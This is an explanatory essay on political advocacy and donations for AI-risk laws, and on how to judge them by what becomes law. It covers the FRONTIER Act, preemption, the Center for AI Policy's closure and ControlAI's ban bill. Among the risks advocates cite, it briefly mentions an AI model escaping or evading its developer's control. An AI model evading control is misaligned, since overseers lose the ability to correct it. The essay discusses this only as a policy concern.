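# Judging political advocacy and donations on AI risk by the laws they produce

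## How lobbying and campaign money can lead to a law

Political advocacy on AI risk is the attempt to get governments to pass laws against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nonprofit groups, individual donors and some AI companies pay for this advocacy, which includes lobbying (trying to persuade lawmakers or their staff to support or oppose particular legislation), public campaigns, and election spending for or against candidates. Most of it happens in the United States, with a smaller effort in the United Kingdom. Much of the AI industry spends heavily to shape the same laws to its own preferences. In 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress, according to a count by the campaign-finance group Issue One reported in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

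### What advocates fear and what they ask for

Advocates worry that an advanced AI model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or that it might escape its developer's control. Some think this loss of control could end in human extinction. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill now in Congress, includes some of these dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models,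 which it identifies by their use of more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Most of its publication and audit duties fall on developers that also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

The laws that advocates seek differ in how much they demand. A transparency duty requires a developer to publish its safety plan and follow it. An audit duty requires it to hire an outside body to check that it follows the plan. Incident reporting requires it to tell the government when, for example, someone steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The FRONTIER Act includes versions of all three. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to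 90. Licensing would go further by requiring a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips, chiefly to China. The most sweeping demand is a ban on building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task.

### Persuading lawmakers and replacing them

Lobbying and public campaigns work on the lawmakers already in office. A lobbyist meets a member's staff, supplies arguments and often draft wording, and asks the member to sponsor, amend or block a bill. A public campaign gets constituents to ask for the same thing. The target can change as a bill moves from the legislature to the governor. In 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March and asked the governor for a veto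 in May. The governor signed it anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

Election spending changes who sits in a legislature, or what its members fear will happen at the next election. A Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress in June 2026 shows both effects. Groups with money from investors in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety-reporting law for AI developers. Groups with money from Anthropic, a rival developer, supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same act, so the result may have mattered little on this one issue. Molly White, who researches the technology industry's political spending, said in a story on WYSU that a single junior member would have little influence on AI law anyway. In her view,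 a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Brad Carson, who co-founded a group on Bores's side, has a similar aim. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes his statement that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

Money spent on elections leads to a law only if someone also drafts a bill and lobbies for it, because a newly elected ally needs a bill to vote for.

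### The legal forms of political giving

In the United States, the legal form of the recipient determines how much a donor may give, whether the gift lowers the donor's taxes, and whether the public learns the donor's name. The table gives the federal rules for a gift from an individual. States set their own limits on gifts to state candidates.

| Recipient | What it may do | Most one person may give (2025–2026) | Tax-deductible | Donors' names public |
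|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Lobby within limits; no support for or opposition to candidates | No limit | Yes | Usually not |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Lobby without limit; some election work | No limit | Generally not | Usually not |
| Political action committee (PAC) | Give limited sums to candidates | $5,000 a year | No | Yes |
| Super PAC | Spend without limit on elections, but not give to candidates or coordinate with them | No limit | No | Yes |
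| Candidate's campaign | Run for office | $3,500 per election | No | Yes, above a small threshold |

The terms 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) refer to paragraphs of the US tax code. Most charities may choose to have the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, measure their lobbying by what they spend on it. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, these charities may spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 they spend on their exempt purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $3 million a year may therefore spend $300,000, or 10 per cent, on lobbying. One that spends $17 million reaches the ceiling, at just under 6 per cent of its budget. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a tax of 25 per cent on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively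 over a four-year period may lose its tax exemption. The rule is stricter for private foundations, the usual form for a wealthy family's giving. Under a Treasury regulation on FindLaw, any spending they do on lobbying incurs a tax.

Charities may not support or oppose any candidate, directly or indirectly, but the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* says they may publish voter guides and hold public forums and registration drives that favour nobody. According to the IRS, a 501(c)(4) may make lobbying its primary activity and may do some campaign work, as long as campaign work is not its primary activity. However, donors to a 501(c)(4) generally cannot deduct their gifts, as the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* explains. Many advocacy organisations therefore run a charity for research and education alongside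 a 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates direct gifts to a candidate's campaign, known as hard money. An individual can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's chart *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). A primary and a general election count separately, so one person could give $7,000 to a candidate who ran in both. An individual can also give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year. Both limits are about to change, because the commission adjusts them for inflation in odd-numbered years and the candidate limit ran only to the general election of 3 November 2026, according to an FEC notice, *Contribution limits for 2025-2026* (Stoetzer, 2025).

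Super PACs may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, but they must report their donors. When a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name, and the public may never learn who funded the nonprofit. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises one of the main AI safety groups for using this arrangement.

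### The main organisations

Two networks do most of the election spending on AI, and each has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Other groups mainly lobby and run public campaigns.

- Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that favours AI safeguards; its founders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, and Anthropic is its largest known donor.
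- Its three super PACs are Public First, which works with both parties, Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, as Citation Needed's *Public First* sets out.
- Leading the Future is a super PAC that wants one light national framework in place of state rules; its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* it funds Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.
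- Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson also helped to found, lobbies in Washington for AI safeguards.
- Encode began as a student movement and works for AI safety laws in the states and in Congress.
- ControlAI campaigns in Britain and the United States for a ban on superintelligence.

### From draft to law

In Congress a measure may begin as a discussion draft, which is bill text that its authors publish for comment before introducing it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released one on AI in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows.

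A committee may hold hearings, where witnesses testify. The next step is the markup, a session in which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The committee's chair can usually decline to schedule either one, and most bills never leave committee. If the committee approves the bill, the majority party's leaders largely decide whether the full House votes on it. The Senate has its own committees and its own vote. Most bills there need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and force a final vote. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so even a united party will need four Republican votes.

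The two chambers must pass identical text. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill dies if it has not completed these steps when the two-year Congress ends, and its supporters have to introduce it again. H.R. 9925 will die in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

Backers of a smaller measure often try to attach it to a larger bill that is likely to pass, known as a legislative vehicle. The annual defence bill is the usual choice. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 lawmakers were trying to add chip export limits to the defence bill, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House.

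Some laws also leave rules to be written after the president signs them. The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official 180 days after enactment to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, and advocates and companies would lobby over those too.

State legislatures follow a similar order, with a governor in the president's place. Many sit for only a few months a year, so a bill can succeed or fail quickly. Connecticut's SB 5 went from its committee hearing to the governor in about two months. Utah's HB 286, which would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents, passed a House committee without dissent in 2026 and then died in the state Senate. In February, the White House had written to the Senate majority leader calling it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).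 The bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

A bill in the UK Parliament goes through five stages in each House. First reading is a formality, and second reading is a debate on the principle. Members then go through the text line by line in committee, amend it further at report stage and take a final vote at third reading. The Commons and the Lords exchange amendments until they agree, and then the monarch gives royal assent. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable, so government bills usually pass. Private members' bills, which come from members who are not ministers, rarely do. A British campaign for a new law therefore depends heavily on government support.

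### Preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, under the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation states that it overrides state law. In implied preemption, courts infer this from a federal law's structure and purpose, for instance because a company could not obey both sets of rules. A federal law with a preemption clause can also implicitly override state laws that the clause doesn't cover, so its full reach is hard to predict from the text.

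Whether the federal government should override state AI laws has become the central American dispute over AI law, because the states have legislated while Congress has not. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Safety advocates' wins in the United States are therefore mostly state laws, which a single act of Congress could void. The industry's first large attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws. A White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission followed in 2026. None of these is a statute, and the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the administration cannot displace state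 laws without one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Supporters of preemption want one set of national rules. At a debate in Washington in December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of some states. Fiefia answered that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He also said that states should keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

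How much safety advocates would lose under a federal law depends on its wording. The discussion draft of June 2026 proposed to preempt state laws for three years. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no end date but is narrower. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those three subjects are the core of Fiefia's bill. Advocates could win federal duties on all of them but lose the chance of stricter ones in the states. In November 2026 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Obernolte has not agreed to the change. Trahan has published a summary but not the full text, so it is not yet clear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

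## Whether enacted law is the right measure of success

An advocacy group can hold hundreds of meetings in Congress without changing the law. The strictest test of such a group is whether the legal change it wanted became binding. Critics think this test rests on a misunderstanding of how politics works, but the closure of an AI lobbying group in 2025 is a difficult case for their argument.

### The case for the test

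Laws bind companies in a way that promises do not. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group in Washington, gives an example in his seven-part series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). OpenAI had promised to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research and, by his account, broke the promise without financial consequence. An executive order is firmer than a promise, but a president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI after returning to office. Laws tend to last longer because Congress rarely repeals them.

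Enactment is also public, so anyone can look up a law's text and effective date, whereas donors cannot see much of what lobbyists do. Green-Lowe reported that three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, and that the edits would have made the bills significantly better at reducing risk. He could not name the offices without breaching Washington etiquette, so donors had to take his word for it.

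Advocates who fix a demand in advance will find it harder to redefine success later. When the Center for AI Policy sought money for its 2025 budget, it said its primary goal was to persuade Congress to pass AI safety legislation. In the same appeal, it described its record as strong and named drafting and publishing its own model bill as its biggest accomplishment. A good model bill may be a useful step, but a group can publish one without persuading any legislators.

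### Teles and Schmitt's case against it

Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director for Senator Bill Bradley, set out the opposing view in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). They accept that funders pay for changes in policy and that advocates must eventually show progress towards them, but they reject evaluating advocacy with methods designed for charities that deliver services. An advocate may have nothing to count for years, unlike a food bank, which can count the people it feeds each day.

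Advocates can work for decades without visible progress and then succeed quickly when conditions change. Teles and Schmitt cite "don't ask, don't tell", the rule that barred openly gay people from the US armed forces, which was repealed in 2010 after a long period of quiet persuasion and litigation. A funder who judged that work by its legislative results a few years earlier would have found none and might have stopped paying for it.

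Most campaigns fail, including well-run ones. The article mainly illustrates this by comparing two American campaigns that were decided around 2010. Supporters of health care reform had worked for decades and had already failed once, in the early 1990s. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, media work, coalitions and local organising. They gave presidential candidates a workable plan and brought likely opponents, such as small businesses, into talks years ahead. Their campaign led to the Affordable Care Act. Supporters of cap and trade, a system that limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit, ran a similar campaign for more than a decade. They had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a wide range of well-funded environmental groups behind one plan, and substantial support from large businesses, but their bill never reached the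 Senate floor.

Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", and say most campaigns end like cap and trade. Two cases cannot establish that luck decided the outcomes. The campaigns asked for different things, and Teles and Schmitt allow that one may have had more skill or enthusiasm behind it. Still, someone who knew only the results could not reliably tell which campaign was better run.

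Advocates also face opponents who learn, so a tactic's past success is weak evidence that it will work again. Flooding Congress with phone calls once signalled mass support, but it became nearly useless when every group did it. Public-interest lawsuits were a powerful new tactic in the 1970s, until their targets built organisations of their own and found ways to push back.

Funders who cannot wait for a law often ask for milestones, such as a number of co-sponsors, a state ballot win or a modest first bill, but these can be misleading. A state victory may depend on local conditions. A modest bill can convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and it can exhaust the activists who would have pushed for more. An early win can also provoke opponents. State AI laws may have done this, since they gave the industry its reason to seek federal preemption.

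Credit for a law is also hard to assign. The health law owed something to Dartmouth College research on containing costs and to political organising that was not about health care. No single group caused it, though many will claim to have been decisive, and estimating each group's share requires separate methods. A law's fate can also remain uncertain after it passes. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous but was gradually undone, while airline deregulation survived strong early opposition. Advocates can also make gains when their proposal fails. The Equal Rights Amendment never entered the Constitution, but its supporters won much of what they wanted through the courts.

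Teles and Schmitt advise funders to spread their money across many groups, strategies and even issues, to expect most of these bets to fail, and to judge the return on the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. They also recommend evaluating advocates instead of individual campaigns, by asking whether an organisation changes its tactics when they stop working, whether it attracts talented people, and whether others in its field listen to it and trust it. This takes judgement more than measurement. They compare the evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst, who pieces together a picture from official figures, informants and known lies. They praise conservative foundations whose staff read their grantees' work instead of asking for metrics and long reports.

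Both men looked back on the article in an interview with a British consultancy, Firetail's *A shield not a sword* (2023). Teles said he had meant it as a shield for people facing unreasonable demands from donors. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which advocates must have a bullet loaded but chance mostly decides when it fires. He therefore thought a group that passes a bill may have had a terrible strategy and good luck. Schmitt complained that much evaluation is self-justification and urged funders to study what they do not already know. Neither man rejected measurement altogether. Teles wanted groups to measure whatever bears on their own strategy, but he worried that the exercise turns into an audit once donors look at the numbers.

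### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP, a 501(c)(4), began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and it had ten staff by January 2025. It wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI models and to create a small federal office that could block a model's release if the audit was unsatisfactory. A former staff member described this as a licensing regime. CAIP's model bill also covered developers' liability for disasters, security rules for the largest data centres, and emergency powers for the government.

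By May 2025, CAIP had counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 appearances in mainstream media. It had endorsed about a dozen bills, and three congressional offices had quoted it in their press releases. However, the three bills it had helped edit did not pass, and its own model bill had no powerful sponsor. Green-Lowe said the edited bills failed because Congress passed almost nothing on any subject.

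He also said that CAIP had never expected to win by a set date. It wanted to have a bill and a network of contacts ready for when a disaster or a mass movement made Congress want to act, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led to the PATRIOT Act. He believed that advocates had wasted one such opportunity in spring 2023 because they had no concrete policy to offer when warnings from AI experts and executives alarmed Congress.

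CAIP was doing what Teles calls loading the gun, which means preparing for a crisis. This work is very hard to judge before the crisis comes, because a group that has prepared well may have the same record of enacted laws as one that has achieved nothing.

CAIP ran out of money first. It needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left in May 2025. Open Philanthropy (a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy and several others had turned it down. It had stopped operating by the end of June.

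### Green-Lowe's criticism of funders and the replies

Green-Lowe's main complaint is that the funders never told him what would have counted as success, such as how many bills a group should have edited for $2 million. Open Philanthropy wrote that it respected CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its political skills. It judged that CAIP's counterfactual effect did not clear an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups, but did not say what that bar was. Longview said only that it had more promising opportunities.

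*An Activist View of AI Governance* traces part of the problem to staffing. By its count, the five main AI safety funders had almost four people with a research background for every one with experience of political advocacy. The paper argues that this leads them to favour research, which has about three times as many staff as advocacy in US AI governance. The funder ratio is rough, because the author took it from public biographies and chose his own weights for people with some political experience.

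His remedy is a written scoring system like the ones he had used for five years in refereeing grants for homelessness services. Those gave points for measurable results, such as up to eight points for providing as many apartments as the applicant had pledged. For advocacy, he suggested that funders count:

- meetings with politicians;
- events that draw a significant number of politicians;
- favourable mentions in mainstream media;
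- endorsements that congressional offices include in their press releases;
- edits to bills, taking account of their importance.

A funder could still overrule the score, but it would have to explain why.

One grantmaker objected that groups would pad their totals with pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and that nobody accuses food inspectors of creating artificial incentives when they make restaurants wash their dishes. The comparison is weaker than it looks because clean dishes make food safer whatever the owner's motive, while a meeting matters only if it changes what a legislator does. CAIP itself held 406 meetings without getting a law passed. Most items on Green-Lowe's list are the kind of milestone that Teles and Schmitt distrust. Edits to bills are the best item because they at least change legal text.

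Some readers of CAIP's appeal for donations thought the funders might have had good private reasons for turning it down. One warned of adverse selection, meaning that a group every major funder has declined is more likely than most to have a serious problem that outsiders cannot see. For example, it might have offended congressional staff or used up access that a better group needed. Funders gain little by publishing such criticisms, and the people who supply them often want to stay anonymous. Green-Lowe answered that he would probably have accepted such criticisms, but nobody had given him any. A donor in the same discussion also wanted funders to publish their reasons, because brief explanations would save applicants a lot of time.

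Another reader suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow AI down. This was a guess, and Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, since he invested early in Anthropic and had helped fund CAIP.

The former staff member later gave the funders some support, saying that CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in the wrong roles, and that disagreement over its direction had contributed to the early departure of two founding members. Several people who knew the funding world blamed the refusals mainly on CAIP's own shortcomings, and less on general opposition to advocacy. The staff member's most direct answer about CAIP's impact was that nobody really knew.

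The funders relied on judgement and on what trusted people said about CAIP, an informal method close to what Teles and Schmitt recommend. But Teles and Schmitt also want evaluators to know the politics of an issue deeply, and Green-Lowe says the funders lacked that knowledge. Without knowing the funders' reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether they judged CAIP well.

### Which objections defeat the test

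Enactment is a poor test of a single campaign because luck has too much influence on the result. To illustrate how much a donor can learn from it, suppose the donor initially thinks a group is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled group has a 10 per cent chance of winning any one legislative ask, and an unskilled group has a 2 per cent chance. The upper row of the table shows the results of applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In the lower row, skill matters less, so an unskilled group wins 8 per cent of the time. All the starting figures are invented.

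| Chance of winning one ask (skilled / unskilled) | Probability of skill after one failure | After 20 failures | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 2% | 48% | 15% | 83% |
| 10% / 8% | 49% | 39% | 56% |

One failure barely changes the donor's opinion in either row, but twenty count heavily against the group if skill makes a large difference, and much less if luck dominates. Successes work the same way. So Teles's warning about reading too much into victories applies most where skill has little effect on the outcome. Nobody has measured how large that effect is for AI legislation.

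The calculation also treats the 20 asks as independent, which they rarely are. If a dozen bills die in one gridlocked Congress, the donor learns little more than from a single failure. CAIP's record covers only two years and parts of two Congresses, so it is weak evidence of incompetence.

A long record with no progress at all is stronger evidence against a group. Finding a sponsor or getting a hearing is much easier than passing a law, so a competent group should manage one or the other for some of its proposals even in bad years. If a group has pressed many proposals over several Congresses and none has gained a sponsor, a hearing or a vote, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The group might still be preparing for a crisis, as CAIP was, but its donors would need other evidence that the preparation was any good.

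Several of Teles and Schmitt's objections limit what enactment can show, but do not rule it out as a test. Because credit is diffuse, a funder cannot tell from a new law which group was responsible for it. The funder can still see whether the groups it supports are together getting laws passed, which is close to the portfolio judgement that Teles and Schmitt recommend. Their point about adaptable opponents is a reason not to copy old tactics, but when a law passes, its supporters have already overcome those opponents. Their warning about interim goals is even a reason to use enactment, since it applies most strongly to the meetings and co-sponsors that people count when they have no law to show.

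Simply counting enacted laws fails for two other reasons. First, it leaves out defensive work. When the Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws, the moratorium's opponents won a major victory, but it produced no new law. Advocates can address this by naming in advance the provision they want to stop. Second, the count favours bills that are easy to pass. Green-Lowe gave less priority to bills that would fund voluntary standards and research computing, because he expected Congress to pass them anyway once it turned to AI. A group that concentrated on those bills might get credit for new laws without changing anything. Evaluators therefore have to consider how much a law would achieve and whether it would have passed regardless.

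Teles and Schmitt's advice to wait fits AI less well than most causes. Many people who fund work on AI risk think extremely dangerous systems could arrive within a few years. Green-Lowe estimated that even a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might not produce working regulations until October 2027. Donors who expect such systems that soon have to judge their choices before most of the results are in.

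### Judging a decision apart from its result

A donation can be a good decision even if it achieves nothing. In the summer of 2001, Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights, and President George W. Bush was negotiating a guest-worker programme with Mexico. Both initiatives failed after the September 11 attacks turned national attention to security. Green-Lowe argues that people who had given money to these causes were unlucky and had not chosen badly. Earlier that year, the US Chamber of Commerce had backed tax cuts that did pass. The only meaningful difference he sees between that support and other groups' support for the Patients' Bill of Rights is that the tax cuts came up before the attacks. Firetail likewise argues that an outcome does not show whether the strategy behind it was good or bad.

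Judging a decision to donate requires asking what the donor could have known at the time about how likely the proposed law was to pass, how much good it would do, and how much the money would raise its chances. At least one major funder told Green-Lowe that it tried something similar, estimating how much good a group's proposed laws would do and then asking how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe did not understand why this counted against CAIP, whose proposals were less likely to pass than most but would do much more good if they did.

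Whether a strong law is worth more in expectation than a modest one depends on how much more good it would do and how much less likely it is to pass. Suppose the strong law would do ten times as much good. It is worth half as much as the modest law if it has a twentieth of the chance of passing, and twice as much if it has a fifth. How close a bill has come to passing is an imperfect guide to its chances, particularly for a group like CAIP that was preparing for a crisis, because a bill with no sponsor today could move quickly after a disaster.

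Donors can guard against hindsight bias by writing down their estimates before they give. Longview says it includes quantitative predictions in its grant recommendations. If a grant had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a law, its failure is almost no evidence about whether making it was a good decision. But a funder that has made 100 such grants should have seen about five succeed. If its estimates were right and the grants were independent, the chance of no successes would be about 0.6 per cent.

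## Writing a legislative ask that can be tested

A donor who writes down a 5 per cent chance that a grant will lead to a law also has to write down which law. If the demand is vague, almost any later statute can pass for the one the donor paid for. A testable legislative ask states:

- whom the law would bind;
- what they would have to do;
- the threshold that triggers the duty;
- who would enforce it, and with what penalty;
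- which legislature should pass it;
- by what date.

For example, an advocate could ask Congress to pass a law by the end of 2027. The law would cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The company would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. Apart from the deadline, these terms resemble those of the FRONTIER Act, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. In January 2028 anyone could check whether such a law existed.

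Even an ask with all six parts can be too loose. California's transparency law makes large developers publish safety plans but has no realistic way to make them informative. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) writes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a short plan written in general terms. An advocate who had asked only for published safety plans would have to count xAI's plan as a success.

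Under the House text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weakness because a company that forecasts enormous benefits could justify a large risk. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the Washington lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to leaving that calculation to the companies.

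Thresholds can go out of date. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the official in charge of the act could raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover them. An ask also needs a deadline for compliance, not just for the vote, since this bill would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their plans.

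Before negotiations start, the advocate should also write down the weakest version of the law worth accepting and the terms that would make the bill worse than no bill. The weakest version might drop the yearly audit but keep the duty to publish and follow a plan. The unacceptable terms are usually those that would take something away, such as stronger state laws.

### ControlAI's statement and its draft bill

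ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has published both a vague ask and a precise one. The vague ask is its four-sentence *Campaign Statement*, which more than 100 UK parliamentarians support. The statement begins with the view of Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence and calls on the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". ControlAI's precise ask is its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has 42 sections.

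| Part of the ask | Campaign statement | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Unclear; presumably developers | Any person or company acting in the UK, and the Crown |
| Duty | "Binding regulation" of some kind | Do not develop, deploy or operate superintelligence; do not automate AI research; take precautions set by regulation |
| Threshold | "Most powerful", with no definition | A system able to do serious damage to UK security by defeating or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
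| Enforcer and penalty | None | The Home Secretary; up to life in prison, or for companies a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Legislature | The UK Parliament, by implication | The UK Parliament |
| Date | None | In force three months after royal assent; no target date for passing it |

The bill's threshold is hard to apply because nobody can test whether a half-built system could defeat an army. The drafters therefore added four "precursor skills" that regulators could measure: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Work designed to materially improve any of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and doing it intentionally would be a crime. An improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in the skill. A company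 that deliberately trained a model to be much better at hacking could therefore break the law even if nobody thought the model was close to superintelligence. The ban is much wider than its title suggests, and supporters and critics can discover this only because ControlAI published the full text.

The text also has gaps. It would require the Home Secretary to write rules on precautions but sets no deadline. It leaves the size of the fine for breaking those rules to later regulations, and its penalty clause cites the wrong subsection for the offence.

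Some laws would satisfy one document but not the other. If Parliament required developers to publish safety plans, as California does, that would satisfy the statement but bring the ban no closer. The same is arguably true of ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would give the government a last-resort power to shut AI systems down. A voluntary agreement between ministers and AI companies would satisfy neither document, because it would not be binding.

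Passing the whole bill would not achieve ControlAI's larger aim. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. But the bill can only oblige the Home Secretary to seek that agreement and to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months, so a minister could obey the law without securing a treaty.

These differences matter when ControlAI reports its progress. A politician who signed the statement has agreed to regulation, not to a ban. Yet in California Insider's article about the signatories, *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, says that countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the British government has declined to back the bill but is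 considering narrower measures on national security. If ministers pass one of those measures, ControlAI could fairly claim a win under its statement, but a donor who gave money for a ban should record a failure, perhaps with some credit for a useful by-product.

### Large asks and modest ones

ControlAI's bill is a large ask and is unlikely to pass. An American equivalent is Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal, which would create an agency to enforce a ban on superintelligence and impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies that broke it, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. California and New York have passed transparency laws, which were modest asks.

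People who prefer large asks argue that modest laws use up political will. Politicians who have voted for one AI law may feel they have dealt with AI. Teles and Schmitt gave the same warning about modest bills in general. Bullock, who is sympathetic to gradual progress, also worries that federal laws are so hard to pass that a reasonable framework written in 2026 might stay in place indefinitely, even if more capable models later needed much stricter rules.

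One argument for modest laws is that they lead to stronger ones. Bullock says that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were always meant as a foundation, and there is some evidence that they have worked that way. Illinois added outside audits to the transparency duties that the other two states had adopted. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026 then copied some of California's wording almost exactly and proposed stronger audits than those in Illinois. This sequence does not prove that each law made the next one easier to pass. Trahan wrote that she was motivated by Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and that announcement might have led to a federal bill even without the state laws.

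Bullock also argues that a modest federal law would build the expertise that a stronger law would need. Writing technical rules and supervising auditors takes years of practice, and a government that starts only after a disaster will do it badly. He concedes that the Commerce Department, which would do this work, might not make it a priority under its current secretary, but thinks the legal powers would still be available to a government that wanted to use them.

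Much of the disagreement is about how passing a modest law changes the chances of a strong one. Suppose a modest law is available now, and a strong law that would do ten times as much good has a 20 per cent chance of passing later if advocates turn the modest one down. If the modest law is worth 1 unit, refusing it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. Accepting it is worth 1 + 9*r*, where *r* is the chance that the strong law later replaces it. This exceeds 2 when *r* is above about 11 per cent, so advocates should accept unless the modest law would cut the strong law's chances by nearly half. If the strong law had less than a 10 per cent chance without the modest law, they should accept even if the modest law would rule it out. The figures are invented, and they leave out the benefit of having some protection sooner.

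Nobody has good estimates of *r*, but it probably differs between legislatures. A state that passes a weak AI law can amend it at its next session, and states have kept building on one another's laws. Congress seldom returns to a subject, so the fear that a weak law will use up political will is more reasonable there.

The calculation also assumes that the modest law only adds protections. A law that removes some can be worse than no law, and the main federal proposal of 2026 would have added some protections and removed others.

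### The dispute over the Great American AI Act

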